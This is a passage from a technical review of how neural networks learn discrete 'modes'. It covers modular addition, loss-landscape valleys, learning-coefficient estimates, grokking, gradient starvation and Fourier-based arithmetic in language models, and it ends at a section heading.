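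Vaintrob sketched how a network that has memorised its training examples might never generalise, however long it trains with weight decay. Suppose the total norm is fixed and the memorising solution uses all of it. With three factors, a new mode that takes a small share ε of the squared norm has a strength proportional to ε^1.5, while the memorising solution loses strength in proportion to ε. For a small enough ε, this exchange makes the loss worse, and training would undo it.

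Vaintrob wasn't sure that realistic networks get stuck, and thought that those that seem stuck might only be moving extremely slowly. Truong and colleagues' fixed-norm networks did generalise, though some took far longer than others. Random starting weights give each mode some initial strength, which may be enough to carry a few modes past the point where further growth lowers the loss.

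## Modes as regions of the loss landscape

Whether a network can move from one solution to another depends on the shape of the loss landscape between them. Each point in this landscape is a full set of weights. A mode corresponds to a region that contains every point where the mode's circuit works, whatever the other weights are. The loss rises when the weights move in a direction that damages the circuit and stays low when they move in other directions, so the region resembles a valley whose floor has many dimensions. Two of these valleys intersect at the points where both circuits work.

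### Flat and sloped valleys

Suppose that x measures how far circuit A is from working, and y measures the same for circuit B. If either circuit alone is enough for the lowest possible loss, a simple formula for the loss is x²y², which is zero whenever x or y is zero. This landscape has two flat valleys, one along each axis, that cross at the origin. If both circuits together do better than either alone, the formula needs an extra term, for example

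x²y² + c(x² + y²),

where c is a small positive number. Each valley floor now slopes down to the origin, which is the only point with zero loss.

Gradient descent behaves differently in the two landscapes. Suppose it starts at x = 2 and y = 1 and takes very small steps. In the flat landscape, x² and y² shrink by equal amounts, so their difference stays at 3. The path ends at x = 1.73 and y = 0. B works there, but A never forms. In the sloped landscape with c = 0.01, B still forms first, because y shrinks about 300 times as fast as x near the same point. The slope then moves the weights slowly along the valley until A works too.

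Vaintrob and Rimsky contrast flat and sloped valleys in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. With flat valleys, a network should usually stop after learning one circuit. If it learns several, they should appear together, since only a path that starts near the diagonal reaches the point where the valleys cross. With sloped valleys, the network should learn circuits one after another.

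The prediction that training stops on a flat floor applies to plain gradient descent, but not to fixed-length steps, which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used.

### Images with two redundant cues

To find out which kind of valley real networks have, Vaintrob and Rimsky built a task with two known solutions. They blended images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with blocky black-and-white patterns. They gave each pattern a random label from 0 to 9 and paired it only with images of that digit. A network could therefore classify a blended image by recognising the digit or by remembering the pattern's label.

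A network trained only on the blended images learned to use both the digit and the pattern. It correctly classified about 95% of the blended images and more than 50% of the images that showed only a digit or only a pattern, where guessing would get 10%. The lower figures may understate how much it had learned about each cue, because it had never seen either one alone during training.

For their main tests, Vaintrob and Rimsky used a different version of the network, with extra pretraining on each cue alone. This pretraining made the measurements clearer, but it also partly built in the separation between the two circuits. They report that the ordinary version behaved similarly in a few quick checks.

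### Disabling one circuit

They looked for a change to the weights that would disable one circuit and spare the other. To find it, they used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. At a minimum, moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht². For t = 0.1, the rise is about 0.05 if h is 10 and about 0.00005 if h is 0.01.

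Vaintrob and Rimsky computed one Hessian for the loss on digits alone and another for the loss on patterns alone. To disable the pattern circuit, they started with a direction v in which the pattern loss curves steeply. They then removed the part of v that lies along the steepest digit directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and moved the weights along what remained:

change in weights = t · (v − Σᵢ (v·uᵢ)uᵢ).

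For example, if v is 0.6u₁ + 0.8z and z is perpendicular to all the steep digit directions, the weights move only along z.

The method worked well on the separate cues, making the loss on patterns high while hardly changing the loss on digits. But the loss on the blended images also rose, to roughly a tenth of the pattern loss. Vaintrob and Rimsky had expected to find a flat valley in the loss landscape, a direction that would disable one redundant circuit without changing the loss on the blended images.

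They explained the result with a toy calculation. Suppose each circuit assigns probability 1 to the right label for 90% of the images and guesses uniformly among the ten labels for the rest, so its accuracy is 91%. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the two circuits guess on independent sets of images, both guess on only 1% of the images, and the loss of the combined network is 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. Losing one circuit therefore makes the loss ten times as high, even though the other still gets most images right.

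The slope of the valley depends on how much the circuits' errors overlap. If both circuits did badly on exactly the same images, the combined loss would also be 0.23 and the valley would be flat. If half of those images were the same, the combined loss would be 0.115. Modes in modular addition mostly rule out different wrong answers, so their valleys should slope. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that removing any one key frequency raised the loss.

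### Close to the minimum and further away

The shape of the landscape depends on the distance from the minimum. Vaintrob and Rimsky found that, close to the minimum, the loss was nearly quadratic and the two circuits were hard to tell apart. The directions that disabled one circuit had high curvature, comparable to the ten or so largest eigenvalues, in a task with an effective dimension of around 100. But these directions weren't eigenvectors and looked more like random directions.

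Far from the lowest point of the loss landscape, each circuit had its own "canyon". A point in a canyon was a local minimum in every direction except along the line to the lowest point. The canyons merged into a single bowl near the lowest point.

The sloped formula behaves in much the same way. With c = 0.01, the loss at a distance of 0.05 from the origin is only 6% higher on the diagonal than on an axis, so the two valleys are barely visible. At a distance of 1, the loss on the diagonal is 26 times the loss on an axis. The Hessian at the minimum depends only on the term c(x² + y²), which is the same in all directions, so it can't be used to tell which directions belong to which circuit.

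Vaintrob and Rimsky also tried to separate the circuits of a modular addition network without specifying them in advance. Their search moved the weights away from the minimum along directions based on the Hessian. In the example they show, four modes still formed recognisable circles after the weights had moved 10 units. After 15 units, one circle had broken and three remained. A network can therefore lose one mode while keeping others, though a single example doesn't show how reliably the search separates them.

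### Learning the easiest circuit next

Based on the sloped picture, Vaintrob and Rimsky proposed a "low-hanging fruit prior", where a prior is a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. They argue that gradient descent takes whichever small improvement is easiest at each stage and keeps it while searching for the next. Many other researchers expect training to favour the simplest solution that fits the data.

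They compare two solutions with the same final loss. One consists of two circuits that each require 10 correct parameters and each lower the loss independently. The other is a single algorithm that requires 15. The algorithm is simpler, but the two circuits are easier to find because they can be learned one at a time. If each parameter had an even chance of being right, a random search would need about 1,000 tries for each circuit and about 33,000 for the algorithm. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these numbers only illustrate the advantage of learning in parts.

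This tendency would explain why networks learn several redundant circuits even when one could do the task. It also predicts that a network will at least partly learn both solutions to a task if they are about equally complex, as happened with the digits and patterns. It doesn't predict how many modes a network will learn, because that depends on when the benefit of another mode no longer justifies the norm it adds.

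Vaintrob and Rimsky add that training may overwrite old circuits when a network runs out of weights, but that large circuits mostly survived in their small models. The mode that grew and then disappeared in 575-lab's run is an exception.

The order in which circles form in modular addition fits the theory less well. Vaintrob and Rimsky saw circles form in sequence, but often two or three appeared at or near the same time. They took this as evidence for both kinds of valley, arguing that such groups would be unlikely if the network found circuits one by one at random.

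They had not analysed the timing statistically, and some clustering would occur by chance. If five circles formed at independent random times, there would be a 67% chance that at least two formed within 5% of the training period of each other. Modes of similar initial strength should also cross the threshold for fast growth at similar times, whatever the shape of the valley. Vaintrob later went further in a footnote to *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, writing that all the modes in modular addition form at similar times, often after most of the memorising. A network that learns one small circuit at a time would not produce this pattern.

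### The learning coefficient

The size of a valley may help to determine which solutions a network finds. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss ε goes to zero. Near a minimum, as Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, state the result, this volume follows

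V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, C is a constant, and m is a whole number that is usually 1 but can be larger where valleys cross. When m is 1, reducing the allowed excess loss by a factor of 100 reduces the volume by a factor of 10 if λ is ½ and by a factor of 100 if λ is 1. A smaller λ therefore means good weights are easier to find by chance.

Each minimum has a local learning coefficient. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines the learning coefficient of the whole landscape as the smallest of these local values.

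In an ordinary bowl with d dimensions, λ is d/2, so each weight that affects the loss adds 1/2 to λ, while flat directions add nothing. The table applies the formula to the valleys described above, within a fixed distance of the origin.

| Loss | Landscape | Volume for small ε | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² | One flat valley | proportional to √ε | ½ |
| x²y² | Two flat valleys that cross | proportional to √ε · log(1/ε) | ½ |
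| x² + y² | A bowl | proportional to ε | 1 |
| x²y² + c(x² + y²) | Two sloped valleys | proportional to ε | 1 |

Two flat valleys that cross have the same learning coefficient λ as one, so adding a redundant circuit needn't change λ. Counting the directions of curvature in the Hessian gives the wrong result here. For example, if the loss is x²y², every second derivative is zero where the valleys cross.

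For sloped valleys, the measured exponent depends on the scale. If ε is much larger than c², the slope has little effect and the exponent is closer to ½. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, with one weight and the loss c²w² + w⁴. The coefficient is ½ at very small losses, where the first term dominates, and ¼ at larger losses, where the second term dominates. They therefore propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen loss scale, but say that how to choose the scale is still an open problem.

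Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with thousands of weights, so researchers estimate λ by adding noise. They start from the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with random noise, while a weak pull keeps the weights near the start. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss during the noisy steps − loss at the start),

where n is the number of training examples and a smaller β means more noise. In a bowl, each direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), so d directions give the expected d/2.

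### Measurements in modular addition

Vaintrob and Rimsky used this method at a hackathon in October 2023 and reported the results in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. Their networks had a shared embedding and one hidden layer. For each of five primes p, they trained five networks and averaged the estimates of the learning coefficient. The average grew almost exactly in proportion to p. When they varied the number of weights more than threefold, the larger networks had only slightly higher values.

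They compared these networks with others of the same design that could only memorise. For these, they replaced addition with a random operation in which the order of the two inputs made no difference. Up to p = 25, the coefficient was close to a constant plus 0.8p², which is the number of training examples, since they trained on 80% of the pairs. Above p = 25 the fit was worse, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorise so many pairs.

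The two kinds of growth make sense if the coefficient measures how much a network has to get right. A memorising network must store every training pair, and the number of pairs grows with p², while a mode only has to place p inputs and p answers on circles.

The networks with p = 53 learned between four and seven modes in different runs, but their coefficients were all within about 10% of each other. If every mode added the same amount, a network with seven modes would have a coefficient 75% higher than one with four.

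The size of the coefficient agreed less well with theory. Vaintrob and Rimsky expected an effective dimension of 4p for a network with one mode, which matches a count of two coordinates for each input and two for each answer. Their estimates were close to 8p, or 424 instead of 212 for p = 53. They considered this good agreement because they had expected to be off by more than a factor of ten. They define the coefficient as 2λ in the notation used here, but the usual estimator gives λ, so the true gap depends on whether they doubled their estimates.

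### Why the number of modes might not matter

Vaintrob and Rimsky attribute the near-constant coefficient to flat valleys that cross. Each circuit has its own valley of nearly optimal weights, and a network with several circuits lies where their valleys cross. The coefficient at the crossing equals that of a single valley, as with x²y². They suggest that the factor of two arises because the noise moves the network among weights where at least two circuits work, so each valley requires a pair of modes.

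However, this explanation of the factor of two doesn't follow from the paper's idealised formula. Suppose there are three circuits, each broken by one weight, and any two are enough. The loss is then x²y² + y²z² + z²x². A region where two particular circuits work has λ = 1. But near the point where all three work, the loss stays below ε if all three weights are smaller than about ε^¼. This gives a volume of at least ε^¾ up to a constant, so λ is ¾ there. With an effective dimension of 4p for each circuit, the same calculation gives about 5.3p for a network with four modes and 4.7p for one with seven. These values are fairly close to each other, as in the measurements, but well below 8p.

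A larger problem is that the explanation assumes flat valleys, while Vaintrob and Rimsky's own experiments found sloped ones. If every mode lowers the loss, then every mode matters at a fine enough scale, and the coefficient should grow with the number of modes. They acknowledge that the picture is more complicated near the minimum, and they expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of modes only at intermediate strengths of regularisation. They expect it to grow with the number of modes when regularisation is strong and circuits are small, and they expect the estimate to break down when regularisation is weak.

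*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies another toy network, in which learning one more part does raise the coefficient. This network represents features as the corners of a polygon. Going from five corners to six fixes three more parameters. The loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048, and the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5, or 0.5 for each newly fixed parameter. The constant coefficient in modular addition therefore does not hold for all networks with several parts.

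In *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob later proposed that the coefficient is instead a ratio of the resources a solution uses to the benefit it gives. Memorising one pair uses a small, fixed amount of resources but helps with only one of the p² pairs, so its ratio is proportional to p². A mode uses resources proportional to p and helps with every pair, so its ratio is proportional to p. Seven modes use more resources than four but give proportionally more benefit, so the ratio stays the same.

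This explains all the main measurements, but only roughly. It assumes that each mode lowers the logarithm of the loss by the same amount. That did not hold in the networks that He and colleagues built by formula with a fixed total budget, where going from one frequency to four lowered the logarithm by about 4 and going from four to eight lowered it by about 14.

According to *Memorization-generalization in practice*, noise disables the least efficient circuits first, and an estimate at a single noise level detects only part of the range. Vaintrob's account also predicts that, as the noise increases, the coefficient will stay level while circuits of equal efficiency are disabled and jump when the noise reaches the next group.

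The noise level used to estimate the learning coefficient determines how much detail the estimate can detect. A reader objected that changing the noise level only rescales the loss, which can't change the coefficient. That is correct for the exact coefficient, which is defined in the limit of zero excess loss, but the estimate uses a finite amount of noise, and in Bushnaq and colleagues' example the coefficient has different values at different scales. Chen and Murfet reach a similar conclusion for models of text. They use "modes" for patterns in the data rather than parts of a network, and show that under certain assumptions the estimates are insensitive to patterns below a threshold size. Measuring at several noise levels in networks with different numbers of modes would test whether the near-constant value was an effect of scale.

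The measurements also have weaknesses. Watanabe's results assume a small number of possible answers and a practically unlimited supply of examples, while modular addition has p answers and only p² examples. A reader of *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* asked how many of the flat directions came from neurons that almost never respond. Those directions would provide little evidence about modes.

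The noise settings also need tuning. For a similar network modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) chose them by searching a five-by-five grid. The agreement within 10% at p = 53, which comes from one small project, is therefore promising but not established as a general property.

### The coefficient during grokking

Vaintrob and Rimsky also estimated the coefficient during training and found that it closely followed the loss on held-out pairs, even though they computed it only from training pairs. A reader was not convinced, because the estimate rose without clearly showing where generalisation began, and the falling training loss could explain the rise. The theory also doesn't strictly apply during training, because the network isn't at a minimum. Vaintrob and Rimsky reduced this problem by restricting the noise to directions at right angles to the gradient.

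*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence from a larger study. It covers 100 networks, each with 1,024 neurons that square their input, trained on addition modulo 53. After the networks fitted the training pairs, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak. It then fell while held-out accuracy climbed sharply and training accuracy hardly changed.

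Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex memorising region to a simpler generalising one. In Bayesian statistics, the free energy of a region is approximately nL + λ·log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ measures the region's complexity. If two regions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller λ has the higher posterior probability when n is large. The theory ranks the regions but, as they acknowledge, doesn't describe how gradient descent gets from one to the other.

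They also estimated the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. This sum rose and fell with the coefficient until the networks generalised, then began to rise while the coefficient kept falling. They interpret this as weight decay continuing to simplify the solution by leaving fewer directions that matter, while the remaining directions became steeper.

Both studies found that the final coefficient grows in proportion to p, but Cullen and colleagues found that it also grows in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, which contradicts Vaintrob and Rimsky's results. The growth with width agrees with a formula Cullen and colleagues derived for a network with K neurons, λ = ½K(3p − 1). Each neuron has 3p weights, and only one direction in those weights leaves its output unchanged, so each neuron adds 3p − 1 to the effective dimension, which is twice λ. With p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the formula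 gives a λ of about 81,000, while an effective dimension of 8p corresponds to a λ of 212. Cullen and colleagues used squared error and no embedding, and either difference might explain the disagreement. They conclude that a wide network's solution is not just a narrow one with spare neurons added.

The formulas alone don't explain why the coefficient falls during grokking. For the memorising stage, Cullen and colleagues derive a value of at most ½pK, or about 27,000 for the same network, which is a third of the value for the generalising stage. The two values are hard to compare because the memorising formula assumes the hidden weights are frozen and leaves them out. The theory would give a lower coefficient after generalisation if many neurons became duplicates or dropped out, which Cullen and colleagues allow for. They didn't count modes, so their results don't show whether the coefficient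 depends on the number of modes.

### Are separately trained solutions really apart?

Two networks trained from different starting weights often end up with different modes. A path of low loss could connect them even if they seem to lie in separate valleys. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, looked for such paths between separately trained image classifiers. Their algorithm moves one network's weights slightly towards the other's, rescales them to keep their variance constant, and trains briefly to bring the loss back down. It repeats these steps until the weights are close to the other network's.

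Tian and colleagues found a low-loss path between the two networks in every case they report for three designs, and conclude that all low-loss weights form one connected region. Their method requires corresponding layers in the two networks to have similar variance, and for the larger designs it had to move the layers one at a time in a carefully chosen order. A limited number of successful paths also can't prove that every pair of solutions is connected. They did not test modular addition.

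For modular addition, a path is easy to construct if the network has enough spare neurons and embedding coordinates to hold both solutions. We start with a network that uses one set of modes and build the circuits for the other set in the spare neurons and coordinates, with their output weights at zero so that the scores and the loss don't change. We then gradually reduce the output weights of the old circuits to zero while raising those of the new ones to full strength. At every point, the scores are a weighted average of the two solutions' scores. Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, the loss never exceeds the larger of the two solutions' losses. Finally, we remove the old circuits, which no longer affect the output.

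Nanda and colleagues' transformer had ample room in its embedding for a low-loss path between solutions with different modes. Such solutions can therefore belong to the same connected region of low loss.

Weight decay can put two solutions in separate valleys of the loss landscape, even if a path connects them without raising the loss on the examples. Along that path, the network has to carry two sets of circuits at once, which raises the penalty on the weights. New circuits also have to start below the threshold for growth.

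## Evidence beyond modular addition

Modular addition has dozens of equally useful modes, any one of which can determine the answer. Few other tasks have so many, so it is not obvious that networks trained on them learn separate modes, that they learn each mode either fully or hardly at all, or that the same causes limit how many they learn.

### XOR and multiplication

XOR is the task most similar to modular addition. Its modes are the Hadamard vectors that Wang and colleagues predicted for the numbers 0 to 63. Each vector, apart from a constant one, corresponds to a set of the six binary digit positions and shows whether each number has an odd or even number of 1s in those positions. XOR adds these parities modulo 2, so the result is odd when exactly one of the two inputs is odd. For example, 5 (000101) XOR 3 (000011) is 6 (000110). In the last two positions, 5 has an odd number of 1s,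 3 has an even number, and 6 has an odd number.

There are 63 such modes, and nothing in the training data makes one more useful than another. Each mode rules out half of the 64 possible answers, so a network needs at least six to identify the correct one. With one mode of strength 1 for each digit, the correct answer scores 6 and the closest wrong answers score 4, a margin of 2. Adding a seventh mode that covers all six digits raises the margin to 4, and using all 63 modes raises it to 64. But if a mode's strength is the cube of its norm, as in the illustration with p = 13, then for a fixed total norm the margin is 0.22 with seven modes and 0.13 with all 63, so the argument for a few strong modes also applies to XOR.

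As held-out accuracy rose, more of the trained network's neurons had over 70% of the power in their weights on one of these vectors, with the same vector dominating all three sets of weights. These neurons also tended to have the largest norms, as in modular addition. Wang and colleagues did not count how many different vectors the network used or test what happens when one is removed, so the experiment supports separate modes but does not show how many there are.

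An analysis in the wrong basis can miss modes. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. The embedding for subtraction contained only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. The embedding for multiplication contained every frequency in roughly equal amounts, mostly as cosines.

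A network that learned only a few modes for multiplication modulo 97 would still use every frequency in the ordinary Fourier transform, just as one that learned every mode would. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 96, so the natural modes for multiplication are waves in the exponent. The ordinary Fourier transform spreads each of these waves evenly over all the frequencies, as either cosines alone or sines alone. Counting the modes would require a Fourier transform over the exponents.

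Furuta and colleagues also tried polynomials. For *ab* + *b*, the network combined the patterns of addition and multiplication. For harder polynomials that don't factorise, the networks did not generalise and no clear pattern appeared.

### Sparse parity has only one mode

In sparse parity, the input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of a few of them at fixed positions that the network has to discover. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) used lists of 40, with three positions determining the answer. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and were trained on 1,000 examples. They memorised the examples first and generalised much later.

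Merrill and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest input weights. Before the network generalised, its predictions depended on a large share of the neurons. Afterwards, they depended on six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. These neurons were no larger than the rest until shortly before held-out accuracy rose. Then they grew quickly, while most of the others shrank towards zero.

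This resembles the growth of modes in modular addition, but the six or eight neurons are parts of one solution. Three inputs can form eight patterns, and a simple parity circuit uses one neuron to detect each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons, and because the numbers match, they suggest that their networks use something similar. A neuron that detects one pattern gives evidence on only an eighth of the inputs. The network has no second solution to add, because the product of any other set of inputs is unrelated to the answer. Sparse parity can therefore test whether learning is all or nothing, but not what limits the number of redundant modes.

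Merrill and colleagues attribute the shrinking to weight decay. Weight decay explains why unused neurons disappear, but not why so few remain in use. A ReLU neuron can be split into two copies, each with all its weights divided by √2, without changing the network's output or the sum of its squared weights. So the penalty is the same for eight neurons as for eighty that divide the same computation among them. More likely, a few neurons grew faster than the rest during training and removed the error that would have made the others grow.

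### When one feature starves another

Ordinary classifiers can often use any of several cues, such as the cow or the grass in a photograph of a cow. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Once the network classifies an example correctly using the common feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning the rarer one.

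With two possible answers, the push from an example under cross-entropy is 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the correct answer's lead. The push is 0.5 when the answers are tied and 0.0067 when z is 5. A feature still unlearned at that point gets about 1/75 of the push it got at the start.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can determine whether a network learns one feature or two. A network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two groups of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate them, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

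The paper also proves a general result for two classes and networks so wide that they behave almost linearly in their weights. If two features of unequal strength occur in some of the same examples, making the stronger one stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Here the network still partly learns the weaker feature, so starvation alone doesn't make learning all or nothing. It could when combined with the growth threshold described earlier, which rises as the first feature reduces the error.

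The experiment with digits and patterns showed that networks don't always stop at one sufficient cue. Whether they learn another depends mainly on how much error the first leaves. In that experiment, each cue failed on some images, and the other could often correct the failures. In the plane, the horizontal coordinate left almost no error once the gap had opened. Modular addition lies between these cases. A single frequency leaves the nearest wrong answers almost tied with the correct one, so adding a second helps a lot, but after four or five, little error remains.

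Learning speed also matters, because two cues that grow equally fast can both become strong before either has removed much of the error. An experimenter could separate the two influences by varying how often the faster cue works. If it determines the answer for 90% of the examples and gives no information about the rest, the error on the remaining 10% still drives the slower cue's growth at full strength. So the slower cue should grow about ten times more slowly instead of stopping.

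*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, a remedy that replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. The penalty keeps the outputs from growing large, so every example retains some error. In the two-dimensional task, it restored the curved boundary. Training with the same penalty could also test whether modes compete for the remaining error in modular addition. If they do, the networks should keep more frequencies.

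### Tasks made of independent parts

Even when a task consists of separate parts, a network may not keep them in separate neurons. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to apply a different function to each of four input numbers. The network could have divided its neurons into four groups, one for each function, but ordinary training mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later.

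A penalty on squared weights does not prevent this, because mixing the signals of several neurons amounts to a rotation, which leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Qian and colleagues obtained separate groups by adding noise to each neuron in proportion to its activity, or to the square root of its activity. Noise of constant size, which has the same effect as weight decay, did not produce them. Too much noise made the network less accurate.

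The four functions might still occupy separate directions in the mixed layers, so the experiment rules out separate neurons but not separate planes. All four parts are also necessary, unlike in modular addition. But the experiment shows that training with weight decay doesn't always produce neurons dedicated to one part each, which are common in modular addition.

### Waves in language-model arithmetic

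Several language models use waves to add, even though they learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text and their sums don't wrap round at a modulus. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. Its scores for the possible answers contained slow waves, which favour numbers of about the right size, and fast waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which favour numbers with the right remainders.

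Zhou and colleagues then removed all the slow waves or all the fast ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the layers of ordinary neurons, or both. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From both kinds of layer | From attention layers only | From neuron layers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The kind of error depended on which waves were missing. Without slow waves in the neuron layers, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its errors were smaller than 6.

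Slow and fast waves are therefore separate parts of the solution, and neither is sufficient alone. The fast waves, however, overlap with each other. A wave of period 10 is enough to determine the last digit, but at strength 1 the margin is only 0.19. Adding waves of periods 5 and 2 raises the margin to 2.5, or 0.83 per wave. Extra frequencies bring the same benefit in modular addition. Only five periods distinguish last digits (10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2), and Zhou and colleagues found four of them. Because they removed whole bands of waves, their results don't show how well the model would do if only one period were removed.

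In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training. When adding two numbers below 100, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. Each number's internal vector was close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its internal vector for the first number with the helix's version of a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual vector for the new number, 6.13 for a fit with the same number of principal components, and 3.09 for a polynomial. Removing the helix directions reduced performance about as much as removing the whole vector. The helix explained less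 in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where it scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models add with a form of the Clock, by turning the helices of *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*. They note that Nikankin and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, and think the models use a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons. The interventions are strong evidence that the models use the waves, whichever description of the neurons is right.

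In modular addition, all frequencies are equivalent, and the starting weights determine which ones a network learns. In language models, however, waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in one model after another, so these periods must come from the training text, where numbers are written in base ten. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the waves depend on training with text. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on addition alone had no prominent fast waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy, and was often wrong by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch but 100% when it started with the number embeddings of a model already trained on text.

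Newer research suggests that these waves can form to different degrees, rather than being either complete or absent. According to the review in *Close enough?* (2026), Štefánik and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's arithmetic depends on how closely its internal representation of the answer follows clean waves. The review also reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single symbol.

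### Skills as discrete units

Michaud and colleagues (2023) extended the idea of all-or-nothing learning to everything a language model does. As *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) summarises their proposal, a model learns many discrete skills, called quanta, in an order that reduces the loss efficiently. The loss looks smooth because it is the sum of many small steps.

Learning skills in separate steps can produce a smooth loss curve. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Once a model has learned the K most common skills, its remaining loss comes from the others, whose total frequency is proportional to 1/K^α. If α is 0.5, learning four times as many skills halves that loss.

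*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this proposal to argue that model size and the amount of distinct text jointly limit how many skills a model learns, since rereading the same text supplies no new examples of rare skills. If every skill requires a fixed number of distinct examples and α is 0.5, learning four times as many skills requires eight times as much distinct text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that a more expressive architecture can learn more skills with the same number of weights and the same amount of text. Both papers derive these limits by assuming that skills are discrete, so the derivations are not evidence for that assumption. Modular addition also has no counterpart to rare skills, because every mode helps with every pair.

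*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the proposal matches measured losses well as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. A rival "Domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next, predicts that loss falls at the same rate with network size as with training time, which seems closer to published results. Both models assume discrete skills, so the comparison tests the order of learning but not whether skills are discrete.

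A more direct test needs a task whose skills are known. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks, some much more common than others, each with two relevant inputs. The loss on each task dropped sharply, usually earlier for the more common tasks. The average loss fell smoothly, over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task. So the average loss can fall smoothly even when the network learns each part abruptly, at least when the experimenter has built the task from discrete parts.

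Even then, a network may not learn the parts the experimenter had in mind. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues built some tasks on top of simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the harder ones were only 1.1 times as common, but when the harder ones were five times as common, it learned most of them first, apparently without building on the simpler ones. Minniti and colleagues also warn that a sudden drop in loss on one task can't show whether the network learned a single reusable computation or several partial ones together.

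For real text, researchers don't start with a list of skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that they have to look for quanta after training, and that what they find often doesn't correspond to an understandable skill. It also points out that the proposal treats skills as independent, although many build on others.

### Modes defined by the text

Chen and Murfet avoid this difficulty by defining modes from the data. They start with a table of how likely each continuation is after each context, give common contexts more weight, and apply a singular value decomposition. This splits the table into independent patterns, the modes, each linking some contexts to some continuations with a particular strength. Saxe and colleagues defined the modes of linear networks in a similar way.

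In the simplest case, a word *x* is always followed by *y*, and *y* never follows anything else. The pair is one mode, and its strength is the square root of the frequency of *x*. The strength is 0.1 if *x* makes up 1% of the contexts and 0.01 if it makes up 0.01%.

These modes differ from the modes of modular addition. If each pair (a, b) counts as a context, every answer is equally common and all p patterns have the same strength, 1/√p, so the decomposition does not single out Fourier waves over any other way of dividing up the answers.

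Chen and Murfet do not claim that networks learn patterns all at once, but their definition suggests a way to test whether they do. For a pair like *x* and *y*, the learned fraction of the mode is the probability that the model gives to *y* after *x*. Tracking this fraction through training, for pairs of many different strengths, would show whether it rises suddenly or gradually.

### Can small tasks tell us about language models?

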